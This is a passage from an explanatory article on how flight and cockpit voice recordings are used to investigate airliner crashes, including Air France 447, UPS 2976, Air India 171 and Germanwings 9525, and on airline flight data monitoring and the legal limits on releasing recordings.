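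These explanations are compatible. The aircraft would not have trimmed itself into a dive without MCAS, but the crew might still have recovered if they had used the trim differently. The recordings show what happened in each second, but investigators must decide which conditions to call causes. A report meant to prevent accidents should include every condition that somebody could change, so leaving out the crew was a mistake. Leaving out MCAS would have been a worse mistake, because training alone would have left the next crew with the same fault to handle.

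Boeing says it changed the software so that MCAS operates only if both sensors agree, activates once for each false reading, and can never overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Comparing sensors protects well against one faulty vane, but it doesn't work if the same conditions affect all the sensors, as happened on Air France flight 447.

### Air France flight 447

Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. Searchers took almost two years to find the recorders, which gave investigators a detailed sequence of events.

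| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes control |
| Next few seconds | Recorded airspeed collapses; co-pilot pulls the nose up; stall warning sounds briefly |
| 02:10:51 | Stall warning starts again and continues for almost a minute |
| Soon after 02:11 | Aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet and begins to fall |
| About 02:11:45 | Stall warning stops; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
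| 02:14:28 | Recordings end, with the nose still 16 degrees up |

The left-hand airspeed reading fell from about 275 knots to 60 knots. Even if the drop had taken five seconds, the aircraft would have had to slow at more than twice the acceleration due to gravity, and the accelerometers recorded nothing close to that. Investigators could therefore reject the reading without examining the probes, where any ice would have melted long before 2011.

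According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the airspeed reading was wrong on the left display for 29 seconds, on the standby instrument for 54, and on the right display for up to 61. The readings had mostly recovered by the time the aircraft began to fall. Ice caused the autopilot to disconnect, but the aircraft stalled because the co-pilot then held the nose up as it climbed and lost speed. Other A330s had met similar icing without crashing.

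The stall warning then stopped while the aircraft was still fully stalled. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack measurements when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the vanes are unreliable at such low speeds. In the stall, air met the pitot probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below this limit, which silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could seem to make things worse because the warning returned as the measured speed rose.

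The aircraft was still stalled when the stall warning stopped at about 02:11:45, as its descent rate and nose-up attitude show. The warning stopped because the computer no longer had data it treated as valid. An analyst who used the warning as a record of the stall would wrongly conclude that the aircraft had recovered.

### Reconstructing the co-pilot's displays

The figure for the right-hand display is given as "up to" because the FDR did not record the airspeed shown there, so investigators had to estimate when it failed and recovered. The FDR stored the airspeed from the left display and the standby instrument, but the right-hand display was the one in front of the co-pilot flying the aircraft.

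Investigators had a similar problem with the flight director, which draws bars on each pilot's display to show whether to raise or lower the nose. The bars disappeared and returned several times as the computers lost and regained usable speeds. The FDR did not store the bars' positions, so investigators had to "rebuild" them, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). They used the recorded flight data and the manufacturer's description of the software to work out what the computers should have displayed.

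In the reconstruction, the bars at times indicated nose-up, even during the stall warning. This could help explain why the co-pilot kept pulling, but AIN's word "slavishly" goes too far, because a reconstructed display doesn't show where a pilot was looking. Errors in the estimated inputs also make the display less accurate. For example, if the calculation brings the bars back two seconds late, a control movement made just after they returned would appear to come before.

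The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) recommended changes that would give later investigators the missing data. It asked regulators to require FDRs to record the position of the flight director bars, and the flight parameters displayed on the right-hand side as well as the left. It also asked ICAO to require image recorders that film the whole instrument panel, with rules to keep the images confidential. The images would capture what the displays showed, and the added parameters would help explain why.

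The BEA also recommended design reviews of the logic that brought the flight director back after it disappeared and of how the stall warning behaved at very low measured speeds. It asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack. These recommendations came from comparing what the aircraft was doing with what its computers accepted as valid. That comparison would be even more important for an autonomous aircraft, because no pilot could explain its decisions afterwards.

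### UPS flight 2976: a crack that no sensor measured

UPS flight 2976, a three-engine MD-11 freighter, crashed on take-off from Louisville in November 2025. Its FDR stored about 450 parameters over 63 hours and 24 flights, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, but none measured the part that broke.

The data looked normal until 17:13:11, about 20 seconds before the recording ended. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that the left engine's readings then became unreliable and its fire parameter changed from "no fire" to "fire". Airport video showed that as the nose lifted, the left engine tore away with its pylon, the structure that holds it to the wing, and passed over the fuselage. From the recorded readings alone, an analyst might suspect an engine fire or explosion.

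The video also showed a fire, but the parameter is weaker evidence of it than it appears. A Boeing engineer testified that tearing off the engine would have damaged wiring and set off the fire alarm, according to WAVE/WKYT's *UPS Flight 2976 ‘flew perfect’ on morning of crash* (2026). The parameter might therefore have changed to "fire" even if nothing had been burning.

The FDR and ADS-B heights also differ. The FDR's radio altimeter measured no more than about 30 feet above the surface, while the last ADS-B position gave 100 feet above the ground and 481 feet above sea level. The ADS-B figures imply a ground elevation of 381 feet, 120 feet below the airport's official elevation, which seems unlikely so close to the runway. The landing gear also hit a warehouse roof, which makes the lower height easier to believe.

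AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash* reported that the CVR recorded a repeating bell for the last 25 seconds. A link with the fire warning is plausible because the FDR recorded one at about the same time, but the timing doesn't establish it. The Boeing engineer testified that the aircraft suppresses the audible fire warning early in a take-off so that it doesn't distract the pilots. If the bell is the ringing that the NTSB later couldn't identify from its spectrograms, its source was still unknown six months after the crash.

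Even the failure to climb needs an explanation beyond the lost engine, because designers of airliners have to ensure that the aircraft can continue a take-off after one engine fails. The FDR showed the right engine speeding up after the separation, while the speed of the tail engine fluctuated slightly. The aircraft stayed at a groundspeed of about 184 knots until about three seconds before the end but gained little height. UPS argued that the crash was inevitable once the pylon separated, according to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026). The NTSB was still using the flight data to study why the aircraft didn't climb and how the separation affected its handling.

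In 1979, the left engine and pylon of American Airlines flight 191, a related DC-10, also came off as the aircraft lifted its nose at Chicago. It climbed to about 325 feet, then rolled left and crashed. The separation had damaged its hydraulics, and the slats, which help the wing produce lift at low speed, had retracted on one side. Boeing told the 2026 hearing that flight 2976's slats had stayed extended. The two accidents began almost identically, but the aircraft lost height for at least partly different reasons, so investigators can't assume that the earlier accident explains the later one.

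### What the broken metal showed

The NTSB found out why the pylon separated by examining the parts that had held it. At the rear of the pylon, two metal loops called lugs surrounded a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing connected them to the wing. The lugs had broken, and so had the race, the steel ring around the bearing's ball.

A fatigue crack grows a little at a time under repeated loads and usually leaves a fairly smooth surface with fine marks. Overstress, a single load too great for the metal, breaks it at once and leaves a different texture. The NTSB's laboratory found fatigue over about 75 percent of the race's fracture surface and overstress over the rest. The fatigue cracks had started around the whole circumference, at the edge of a groove on the inside of the ring. The rear lug had fatigue cracks on both sides. The front lug had fatigue cracks on one side, and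 the other side had broken entirely from overstress.

The cracks had therefore been growing before the flight that the FDR recorded as normal. Pilots who flew the aircraft that morning noticed nothing wrong, and one told investigators that it "flew perfect". Structural parts can weaken substantially before the aircraft's speed, attitude or engine readings change. A strain sensor on the lugs might have detected a change in load, but someone would first have had to identify the lugs as a danger and install the sensor.

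Fatigue in both the race and the lugs doesn't prove which cracked first, but earlier incidents help to settle the order. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that an operator found a broken race and a bent lug in 2002, and a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug in 2007. After the crash, UPS found broken races on three of its 26 MD-11s, none of which had lost an engine. The race most likely broke first, and its pieces then moved and changed the loads on the lugs, which cracked.

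Boeing had believed that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine. This is true only if the same problem doesn't weaken both. If each lug had a one in 1,000 chance of failing during some period, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when a broken bearing overloads both lugs. Similarly, flight 447 had three airspeed systems, but ice from the same weather blocked the probes for all of them.

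Records and testimony showed how people missed the danger. The NTSB found ten earlier failures of this bearing. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, and one to neither. Boeing wrote to airlines about broken races in 2008 and 2011. It did not mention damage to the lugs, and it said the failures did not threaten safety. UPS relied on this and did not require the more detailed inspections.

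In 2014, Boeing asked to postpone the first special inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and the FAA agreed. The accident aircraft had made 21,043. Under the original limit, the inspection would have been due 1,143 flights before the crash and might have found the cracks, although nobody knows how large they were then.

The documents have gaps too. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and its director of fleet operations told the hearing that he didn't know how his predecessors had decided which incidents to report. In May 2026, the NTSB's chair said she hoped to publish the final report, which will give the probable cause, within a year (NTSB, 2026). In July, Funk wrote that it might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027.

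## What recordings show about pilots' actions and intentions

A pilot's intention leaves no physical trace, unlike the cracks the NTSB found in flight 2976's pylon. When a recording shows a harmful control movement, investigators have to establish whether the control moved, who moved it, whether that person meant to, and why. Each question needs different evidence, so investigators can be sure who moved a control without knowing the reason.

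| Question | Evidence that can help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the control move? | Recorded position, the aircraft's response, sounds, wreckage | An electrical fault can change a recorded signal without any movement |
| Who moved it? | Voices, who was in the cockpit, forces on each pilot's controls | An FDR does not identify the hand |
| Was it deliberate? | Repeated actions, responses to warnings and to the other pilot | A mistake can involve the same movement |
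| Why? | Medical records, messages, interviews, earlier flights | Most of this is outside the recorders and may not exist |

A cockpit camera, which pilots' unions oppose, would often show whose hand moved a control.

A pilot can also move a control on purpose without meaning any harm. In February 2015, one engine of TransAsia Airways flight 235 lost power after take-off from Taipei, and the captain shut down the working one. The aircraft crashed into a river and 43 people died. The CVR recorded the captain realising the mistake seconds before impact. In June 1987, a pilot on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 climbing away from Los Angeles reached for two engine-control switches and instead cut off the fuel to both engines. The crew restarted them a few hundred feet above the sea. If the restart had failed, the FDR would have shown two fuel switches moving to cutoff for no apparent reason.

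### Air India flight 171

Investigators faced that kind of data after Air India flight 171 crashed into a medical college hostel in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, just after taking off for London. The crash of the Boeing 787 killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later, which gave the following sequence of events.

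| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | Aircraft lifts off |
| About 08:08:42 | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterwards, both fuel switches change from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | Emergency turbine begins to supply hydraulic power |
| 08:08:52 | Engine 1 fuel switch changes back to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | Engine 2 fuel switch changes back to RUN |
| 08:09:05 | Mayday call |
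| 08:09:11 | Recording ends |

When a fuel switch returns to RUN in flight, the engine's computer automatically tries to relight the engine. Exhaust temperatures rose in both engines, so both had relit. Engine 1's core stopped slowing and began to recover. Engine 2's core kept slowing, although its computer repeatedly added fuel, according to the AAIB. The recording ended 19 seconds after engine 1's switch returned to RUN and 15 seconds after engine 2's, which was too little time for the engines to regain useful thrust.

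The report paraphrases one cockpit exchange, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not. It does not identify the speakers or give the time of the exchange. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) later told Parliament that the preliminary report contained no conclusion.

All of this comes from the forward recorder, because investigators could not download the damaged rear one. The two recorders held the same data, but the forward one had a backup battery, while the rear one depended on the aircraft's main electrical system. The point at which the rear recording stopped would therefore probably have shown when main power failed. If it had stopped before the fuel switches changed, that would have been strong evidence of an electrical failure.

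### What a gap of one second means

If the FDR samples both switches once a second, at the same instant, the recorded one-second gap could represent an actual gap of anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds. For example, engine 1's switch might read RUN at 42 seconds and CUTOFF at 43, while engine 2's reads RUN at 43 and CUTOFF at 44. The switches could then have changed at 42.99 and 43.01 seconds, or at 42.01 and 43.99.

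The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to two seconds. The AAIB's preliminary report does not give the sampling rate. At four readings a second, a recorded gap of one second would mean a true gap of 0.75 to 1.25 seconds.

A gap of a second or more between the two recorded switch changes fits a hand moving from one switch to the next, while a gap of a few hundredths of a second would fit a single fault that affected both circuits, or one person moving both switches together. Commentators who treat "one second" as proof that someone moved the switches by hand are assuming a sampling rate that the report does not state.

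The switches' return to RUN is better evidence that someone moved them by hand. Even at one reading a second, a recorded gap of four seconds means the switches changed position three to five seconds apart. A single temporary fault would have had to clear from the two circuits several seconds apart, whereas a pilot restarting one engine and then the other might move the switches with that delay. This does not show that someone also moved them to CUTOFF by hand, because the crew could have been reacting to a fault.

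### Did the switches move?

An FDR stores the electrical signal from a switch, so investigators need other evidence to show that the switch itself moved. On flight 171, the engines slowed from their take-off speeds as the signals changed, so the fuel did stop. One pilot also believed that the other had cut it off, but he might have inferred this from the engine displays without seeing a switch or a hand move.

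Searchers found both switches at RUN, which matches the last recorded positions. Without the recording, the position of the switches in the wreckage would be weak evidence, because an impact can move controls. For example, the thrust levers in the same wreckage were near idle, although the FDR showed them at take-off thrust until the crash.

The audio recording could help show whether the switches physically moved. A pilot has to lift each switch over a stop before moving it, and the cockpit microphone may have picked up the click, although the preliminary report does not mention one. If specialists find two clicks that match this type of switch just as the signals change, the case for a physical movement will be very strong. A missing click would be less informative, because engine noise after take-off can mask quiet sounds.

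A mechanical explanation also has some support. In 2018, the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787 uses a similar design. Air India had not done the suggested inspection because it was voluntary. The airline had replaced the module that contains the switches in 2019 and 2023, for reasons unrelated to the switches, and had received no reports of a switch defect since. Without the lock, a knock could move a switch, but it would have had to move both switches fully to CUTOFF without moving the thrust levers beside them.

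In July 2026, the Indian minister Murlidhar Mohol told Parliament that an examination of a fuel switch had found no abnormality. This finding does not settle the point, because the switch came from a different 787, although the news agency IANS reported in *Air India Crash* (2026) that it came from the crashed aircraft. A pilot of the other 787 had reported a possible fault on 2 February 2026 after flying from London to Bengaluru, and India's regulator ordered Boeing to test the switch, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026). Eastern Eye's *India says no defect found in Air India Boeing 787 fuel switch* also linked the examination to that flight.

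Boeing was still inspecting the rest of that aircraft's thrust control module at the time. Air India had also checked the switches on its other 787s and found no defects. These results make a widespread design fault less likely, but they provide almost no evidence about the condition of the two switches on flight 171.

### The case for an electrical failure

The Federation of Indian Pilots and the Safety Matters Foundation, an Indian safety group, argue that an electrical failure came first. They cite simulator tests and the time at which the emergency turbine deployed. The turbine is a small propeller that drops into the airflow to supply hydraulic and electrical power. It deploys automatically if both engines fail or if the aircraft loses its main electrical or hydraulic power, so its deployment does not show whether the engines or the power failed first.

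The timing could show whether the turbine was triggered before or after the switches changed. Its pump began to supply pressure at about 08:08:47, roughly four seconds after the second switch changed. If the turbine takes two seconds to drop, spin up and build pressure, something triggered it at about 08:08:45, after the fuel had stopped. If it takes six seconds, the trigger came at about 08:08:41, before either switch changed. The engines also need time to slow down before their loss can trigger the turbine, which leaves even less time for it to start supplying pressure after the switches changed.

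This is a good argument if the turbine is slow enough, but it can't be tested with the published data. The preliminary report gives both times only approximately and does not state how long the turbine takes. It includes a security camera image of the turbine "immediately after lift-off", but lift-off came about three seconds before the switches changed, so the turbine could have come out before or after the change. Investigators could align the video with the FDR and find the first frame in which the turbine is visible.

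A simulator can't supply the missing number unless its designers measured it on a real aircraft. Training simulators have to give pilots realistic handling and warnings, but their designers may simplify the first seconds of a turbine's deployment. Boeing's test data, or a test on a real turbine, would be better evidence.

The electrical explanation also has to account for both engines shutting down. Each engine's computer has its own generator, so a 787's engines should keep running if the aircraft loses electrical power. The failure would therefore also have had to send false shut-off signals to both engines. The previous crew had reported a fault message about a stabiliser position sensor, and an engineer had worked on the fault before the flight. The message shows a fault in one sensor circuit, with no known connection to the fuel system.

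The recordings count against another argument supporters could make, that the engines failed first and the crew moved the switches in response. The engines began to slow only when the fuel stopped. Boeing's procedure for a double engine failure tells pilots to move both switches to CUTOFF and then back to RUN, but the switches stayed at CUTOFF for about ten seconds or more, much longer than the procedure requires. The pilot's question is also odd if the crew were carrying out a known procedure.

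The published evidence makes a physical movement of the switches more likely than an electrical fault. The full FDR data should allow a much firmer conclusion, because a modern recorder normally also stores the state of the main electrical supplies. If their voltages were normal until the fuel stopped, there would be little reason to suspect an electrical fault.

### Who moved them, and was it deliberate?

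Soon after the crash, press reports said that American officials suspected the captain of moving the switches deliberately. *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de, repeated these reports and quoted Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA. In July 2025, Bedford said he was very confident that the fuel control unit had no mechanical fault, and he ruled out an accidental movement. He may have seen unpublished data, but the FAA had certified the aircraft and did not publish evidence that others could check.

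The preliminary report is much weaker evidence against the captain. The co-pilot was flying and would normally have had at least one hand on the control column, while the captain was monitoring and had both hands free. The captain could therefore have moved the switches more easily, but this hardly rules out the co-pilot, who needed only one hand.

Specialists should know which pilot asked the question, because each has a separate microphone. If the co-pilot asked it, suspicion of the captain would grow. But the captain's denial could be true, a lie or an honest mistake, since people who make a slip often believe they did what they intended. A pilot who had moved the switches could also have asked the question to hide it. Investigators can test these possibilities against the exact timing, tone and surrounding sounds, which readers can't get from a two-sentence paraphrase.

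By July 2026, the AAIB had prepared a transcript and a "psychological autopsy", an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The captain's father and the Safety Matters Foundation were asking India's Supreme Court for an independent, court-monitored investigation. The government told the court that investigators had run four simulation tests at a petitioner's request, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). Jain's *Air India Crash* (2026) reported that the pilots' federation wanted the AAIB to consider an American firm's findings as well, and that the government agreed the federation could submit them.

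The AAIB had expected a draft final report in October. On 18 November, the government told the court that the investigation was nearly over and asked for two to three more weeks to follow international procedures (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*). The delay may be routine, because Annex 13 gives the other participating states 60 days to comment on a draft. The final report was still not public, so the AAIB had not published a finding on who moved the switches or why.

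### EgyptAir flight 990

Experts may disagree even when they have complete recordings. EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the investigation, and experts from both countries studied the same recordings.

The relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected. About eight seconds later, the throttles moved to idle and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, pushed the nose down. The relief first officer repeated an Arabic phrase that means "I rely on God". The captain returned and asked what was happening. The two elevators then moved in opposite directions, and the fuel switches for both engines moved to cutoff. The captain asked whether the relief first officer had shut down the engines and called for help to pull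 the nose up.

In 2002, the NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash, but it did not determine the reason for them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this conclusion, arguing that a fault in the right elevator's hydraulic controls could have started the dive. It cited the split elevators and some damaged parts as evidence.

The NTSB explained the split differently. A 767's two control columns can separate if the pilots push and pull hard enough against each other, so the pilots could have moved the two elevators in opposite directions. Force readings from each column would have helped decide between these accounts, but the FDR did not record them. The NTSB therefore tested the elevator faults that Egypt proposed. The resulting elevator movements did not match the recording, and pilots in a simulator could recover from them.

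The NTSB had a stronger case than Egypt, because an elevator fault does not move throttles or fuel switches. Egypt would have needed to explain each of those actions separately. The NTSB was also right not to state a motive, because many Egyptians use the phrase in everyday life and neither recording established what the relief first officer hoped to achieve. Newspapers called the crash a suicide, but the NTSB's probable cause does not use that word.

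### SilkAir flight 185

The recordings from SilkAir flight 185 stopped before the dive that investigators had to explain. On 19 December 1997, the Boeing 737 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Jakarta to Singapore when it went into a steep dive and crashed into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. The CVR had stopped about seven minutes before the dive and the FDR less than a minute before it.

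A pilot can stop either recorder by pulling its circuit breaker, but a broken wire or a power fault can also stop one. In one crash, the recordings were normal until they ended and did not show whether a pilot or a fault had stopped the recorders. Investigators had to reconstruct the dive from a few radar positions and the wreckage, in which the stabiliser was set fully nose-down.

Indonesia's investigators reported in December 2000 that they could not determine the cause of the crash. The NTSB, representing the United States as the country that built the aircraft, disagreed. It argued that sustained nose-down inputs explained the evidence and that no mechanical failure did, and that the captain was more likely than the first officer to have made those inputs. It also thought that somebody had intentionally disconnected the cockpit voice recorder.

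In 2004, a Los Angeles jury found the 737's rudder valve defective and held its maker responsible for the SilkAir accident. The NTSB had blamed the valve for the USAir flight 427 crash, but the American and Indonesian investigators had not reached that conclusion about the SilkAir accident.

The two agencies disagreed largely about how much proof they needed. The NTSB looked for the explanation that best fit the evidence, which was probably deliberate action. Indonesia wanted evidence that established a cause, and without any recording of the dive, it was reasonable to conclude that there wasn't enough. The NTSB's argument is also weaker here than for EgyptAir, because it depended on ruling out mechanical failures one by one, and investigators can rule out only the failures they have thought of.

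### Germanwings flight 9525

Investigators of the Germanwings flight 9525 crash had good evidence on all four questions. The Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015 when it descended into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Searchers found the CVR first. It recorded the captain leaving the cockpit and later asking to be let back in, then knocking, shouting and heavy blows on the door. The co-pilot was breathing but did not answer. Two days after the crash, a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot appeared to have destroyed the aircraft deliberately. It was too early to rule out every alternative, because the co-pilot would also have kept breathing and left the door closed if he had been unconscious.

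The FDR, which searchers found the following week, ruled out the possibility that the co-pilot was unconscious. Shortly after the captain left, the autopilot's altitude setting changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The speed setting changed several times during the ten-minute descent, when only the co-pilot was in the cockpit. On the previous flight that morning, he had also selected 100 feet several times while alone, without causing a noticeable descent.

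Medical records gave a likely reason for the co-pilot's actions. Doctors had treated him for depression, and one had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. The BEA used both the medical records and the recorded flight data to conclude in 2016 that he had planned the crash and intended to die. Without the medical records, his reason would have remained unknown, but they would have been poor evidence on their own because most people with depression never harm anyone.

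### China Eastern flight 5735

The public had very little evidence about the crash of China Eastern flight 5735. The Boeing 737-800 was cruising at about 29,000 feet over southern China on 21 March 2022 when it dived almost vertically, killing all 132 people on board. ADS-B data showed it briefly climbing about a thousand feet before it fell again. A pilot trying to recover could cause such a climb, but an aircraft can also pitch up without pilot input as its speed increases.

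China's aviation regulator published a summary of its preliminary report in April 2022. It found no problem with the crew's qualifications, the aircraft's maintenance or the weather, and said that both recorders were badly damaged. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials who had seen data from the flight data recorder believed someone in the cockpit had pushed the nose down. The regulator's statements in 2023 and 2024 gave no cause.

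The newspaper's report could well be right, since American experts took part in the investigation. But it relied on unnamed officials and did not include the data, so outside analysts could not check whether a control column had moved, how hard anyone had pushed it, or whether the other pilot had resisted. Analysts also cannot infer these details from the absence of a known fault, especially when investigators have published so little about what they tested.

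### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which is called hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when it was false, and judged the details that pointed towards it to be more relevant.

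Investigators know that the aircraft crashed, and this can distort how they judge the pilots' actions. On flight 171, the ten seconds before the first switch returned to RUN can look suspiciously long to someone who knows that the fuel had stopped. The pilots first had to notice the loss of thrust, understand it and look down at the switches, while the aircraft was a few hundred feet above the ground. To judge the delay fairly, analysts should list what each pilot could see and hear at each second, and leave out everything they learned later.

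Investigators can also give other crews the same failure in a simulator without warning them. Even then, the crews tend to perform better than they would in flight, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. If these crews also need ten seconds to respond, the original crew's delay is not a sign of intent.

Investigators can also compare a pilot's words with what pilots say on normal flights. Suppose pilots use a religious phrase on one in five ordinary flights and on half of the flights that they crash deliberately. Hearing the phrase should multiply the odds of a deliberate crash by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. If the other evidence puts those odds at 1 to 1,000, they rise only to 1 to 400. An analyst who listens only to the accident recording cannot estimate how often pilots use the phrase on ordinary flights, and may mistake a common expression for an admission of intent.

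Analysts can also avoid telling some of their colleagues how the flight ended. One group could interpret the cockpit sound up to a certain point without seeing the flight data, while another examines the data without hearing the pilots. For a similar reason, the NTSB's rules say transcribers should not use the surrounding conversation to identify a click. The team can also write down what each explanation predicts before anyone opens a new set of data. For flight 171, they would expect abnormal voltages before the fuel stopped if there was an electrical failure, and normal voltages if someone moved the switches.

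The bias is hardest to control in a psychological autopsy, because relatives and colleagues know about the crash and may remember ordinary behaviour as a warning. Investigators will also find something troubling if they look at enough parts of a pilot's life. Suppose they check two pilots for five kinds of trouble, such as debt, divorce or illness, and each independently affects one pilot in ten. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, even if neither pilot did anything wrong. Investigators can reduce this problem by asking the same questions about similar pilots who did not crash, preferably with interviewers who don't know which pilots crashed.

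## Using recordings for prevention, and protecting them from misuse

Airlines also use recordings to prevent accidents. In flight data monitoring, an airline regularly copies data from its aircraft, usually from a second recorder that mechanics can reach more easily than the crash-protected one. Software compares each flight with preset limits and flags any that went outside them, as Airbus' *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)* explains. Analysts then work out whether a flagged event was a one-off or part of a trend, such as hard landings at one airport.

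### Screening for unstable approaches

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high, descending too steeply or not yet set up for landing when it passes a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. Approach and landing take up 4 percent of flight time but account for 49 percent of commercial jet mishaps, according to *Examining Unstable Approach Predictors Using Flight Data Monitoring Information* (Carroll, 2020). Mishaps are therefore about 23 times as frequent per minute during approach and landing as during the rest of the flight.

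Suppose an airline checks each approach at 500 feet and allows a descent rate of up to 1,000 feet a minute and a speed of up to 20 knots above the target. If the target is 140 knots, an aircraft flying at 163 knots and descending at 1,150 feet a minute breaks both limits. A gust can push the speed over the limit for a single reading, so the software may flag an event only if the excess lasts several seconds.

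The limits an airline chooses affect how many unstable approaches it counts. An airline that moves its check from 1,000 feet to 500 feet will probably count fewer even if its crews fly the same way, because they have had more time to stabilize the aircraft. Airlines can compare their rates only if they use the same detection rules, time window and severity grades. EASA set out to define all three in a study of unstable approaches.

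At most large airlines, an agreement with the pilots' union determines who may access the recorded data. Software removes the pilots' names, the flight number and the exact date before most analysts see the data. For a limited time, one trusted person, often a pilot chosen by the union, can still link a flight to its crew. This gatekeeper can call the pilots, ask what happened and pass on the answer without naming them. For example, if the data shows a fast approach, the crew might explain that a controller had asked them to keep their speed up.

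Removing names protects pilots less at a small company. If only four pilots fly a certain type of jet, their colleagues can probably guess who made a hard landing in March. Protection there depends more on how managers use the information. In one example in NBAA's *Case Studies of Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Programs*, a pilot willingly described an event to colleagues at a safety meeting. NBAA, the American business aviation association, credits a "just culture", in which managers don't punish honest mistakes but may still punish recklessness. It collected these examples to promote monitoring, so they don't show how often managers follow that principle.

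### Does monitoring make flying safer?

In a monitoring programme for business jets, unstable approaches fell from 12.8 percent of flights in 2006 to 4.5 percent in 2009, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group that helped develop the programme. *C-FOQA Data Show Continued Improvement* (Darby, 2013) reports that the rate in 2011 was the lowest in six years.

This is a before-and-after comparison of volunteers, with no control group, and the membership kept growing. If the original members' rate had stayed at 12.8 percent while new members with a rate of 2 percent came to make up 77 percent of flights, the overall rate would have fallen to 4.5 percent without anyone improving. Darby's article notes that trends become more meaningful as participation grows. A larger sample does reduce random variation, but it doesn't correct for a change in who takes part. Analysts could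 avoid this problem by following the same operators from year to year.

A year of good weather could also raise the rate. A member of the programme's steering committee told the Flight Safety Foundation that unstable approaches were 20 times more likely in visual conditions than when pilots were flying on instruments. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported a rise in the rate of unstable approaches during the Covid-19 pandemic but gave no explanation, according to FlightGlobal.

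Fewer unstable approaches should mean fewer accidents, but this is hard to measure directly because accidents are rare. In a programme that covers 100,000 flights a year, with an accident rate of two per million, one accident would be expected every five years. Even if monitoring halved that rate, the drop would take decades to detect. The evidence on how many accidents monitoring prevents is therefore weak, but there is good evidence that it finds hazards. From the weather finding, for example, operators learned where to direct their training, and the programme then helped to write landing guidelines and checked whether crews followed them.

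Since 2016, the NTSB has wanted the FAA to require charter operators to install suitable recorders and set up monitoring programmes. In the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), an advisory committee estimated that the equipment would cost $10,000 to $25,000 per aircraft, with another $10,000 to $50,000 for certification and installation. A small company might struggle to justify that cost.

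### When courts and the public may hear a recording

Annex 13 protects cockpit sound, cockpit images and witness statements more strongly than raw FDR data. The country leading an investigation can release them for another purpose only if a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. Before releasing a recording for a trial or disciplinary case, the authority must first find that an important fact cannot be established without it. The authority then considers, among other things, whom the release would hurt, whether safeguards are available, and whether the recording suggests gross negligence or a crime.

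In the United States, the NTSB may publish the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript but not the sound itself. A party to a lawsuit can obtain unpublished material only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the party can't get a fair trial without it. The judge must then restrict who has access to it and seal any part that becomes evidence. Unlike Annex 13, U.S. law doesn't require the judge to weigh how disclosure would affect future investigations.

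Congress tightened the law after Delta Air Lines flight 1141 crashed on take-off from Dallas in 1988, killing 14 people. The crew had not extended the flaps, and television news broadcast the recording of them chatting about unrelated matters. The new restrictions did not cover investigations led by other countries. In 2000, NBC's *Dateline* broadcast the cockpit recording from American Airlines flight 965, which had crashed in Colombia in 1995, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site.

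A court can release crash recordings while protecting what witnesses told investigators. In August 2015, a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, England, killing 11 people. The pilot survived, and police asked the High Court for material that the accident investigators held. In 2016, the judge released cockpit film but withheld the pilot's statements to investigators, because releasing them might make future witnesses less candid. Prosecutors used the film at the pilot's manslaughter trial, and the jury acquitted him in 2019.

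The judge drew a good distinction between cameras and witnesses. A camera that is already running films the same events whatever a court later decides, while a witness can choose to say nothing. But the distinction works less well for cockpit sound, which partly records what people choose to say.

### Pilots' objections to longer recordings

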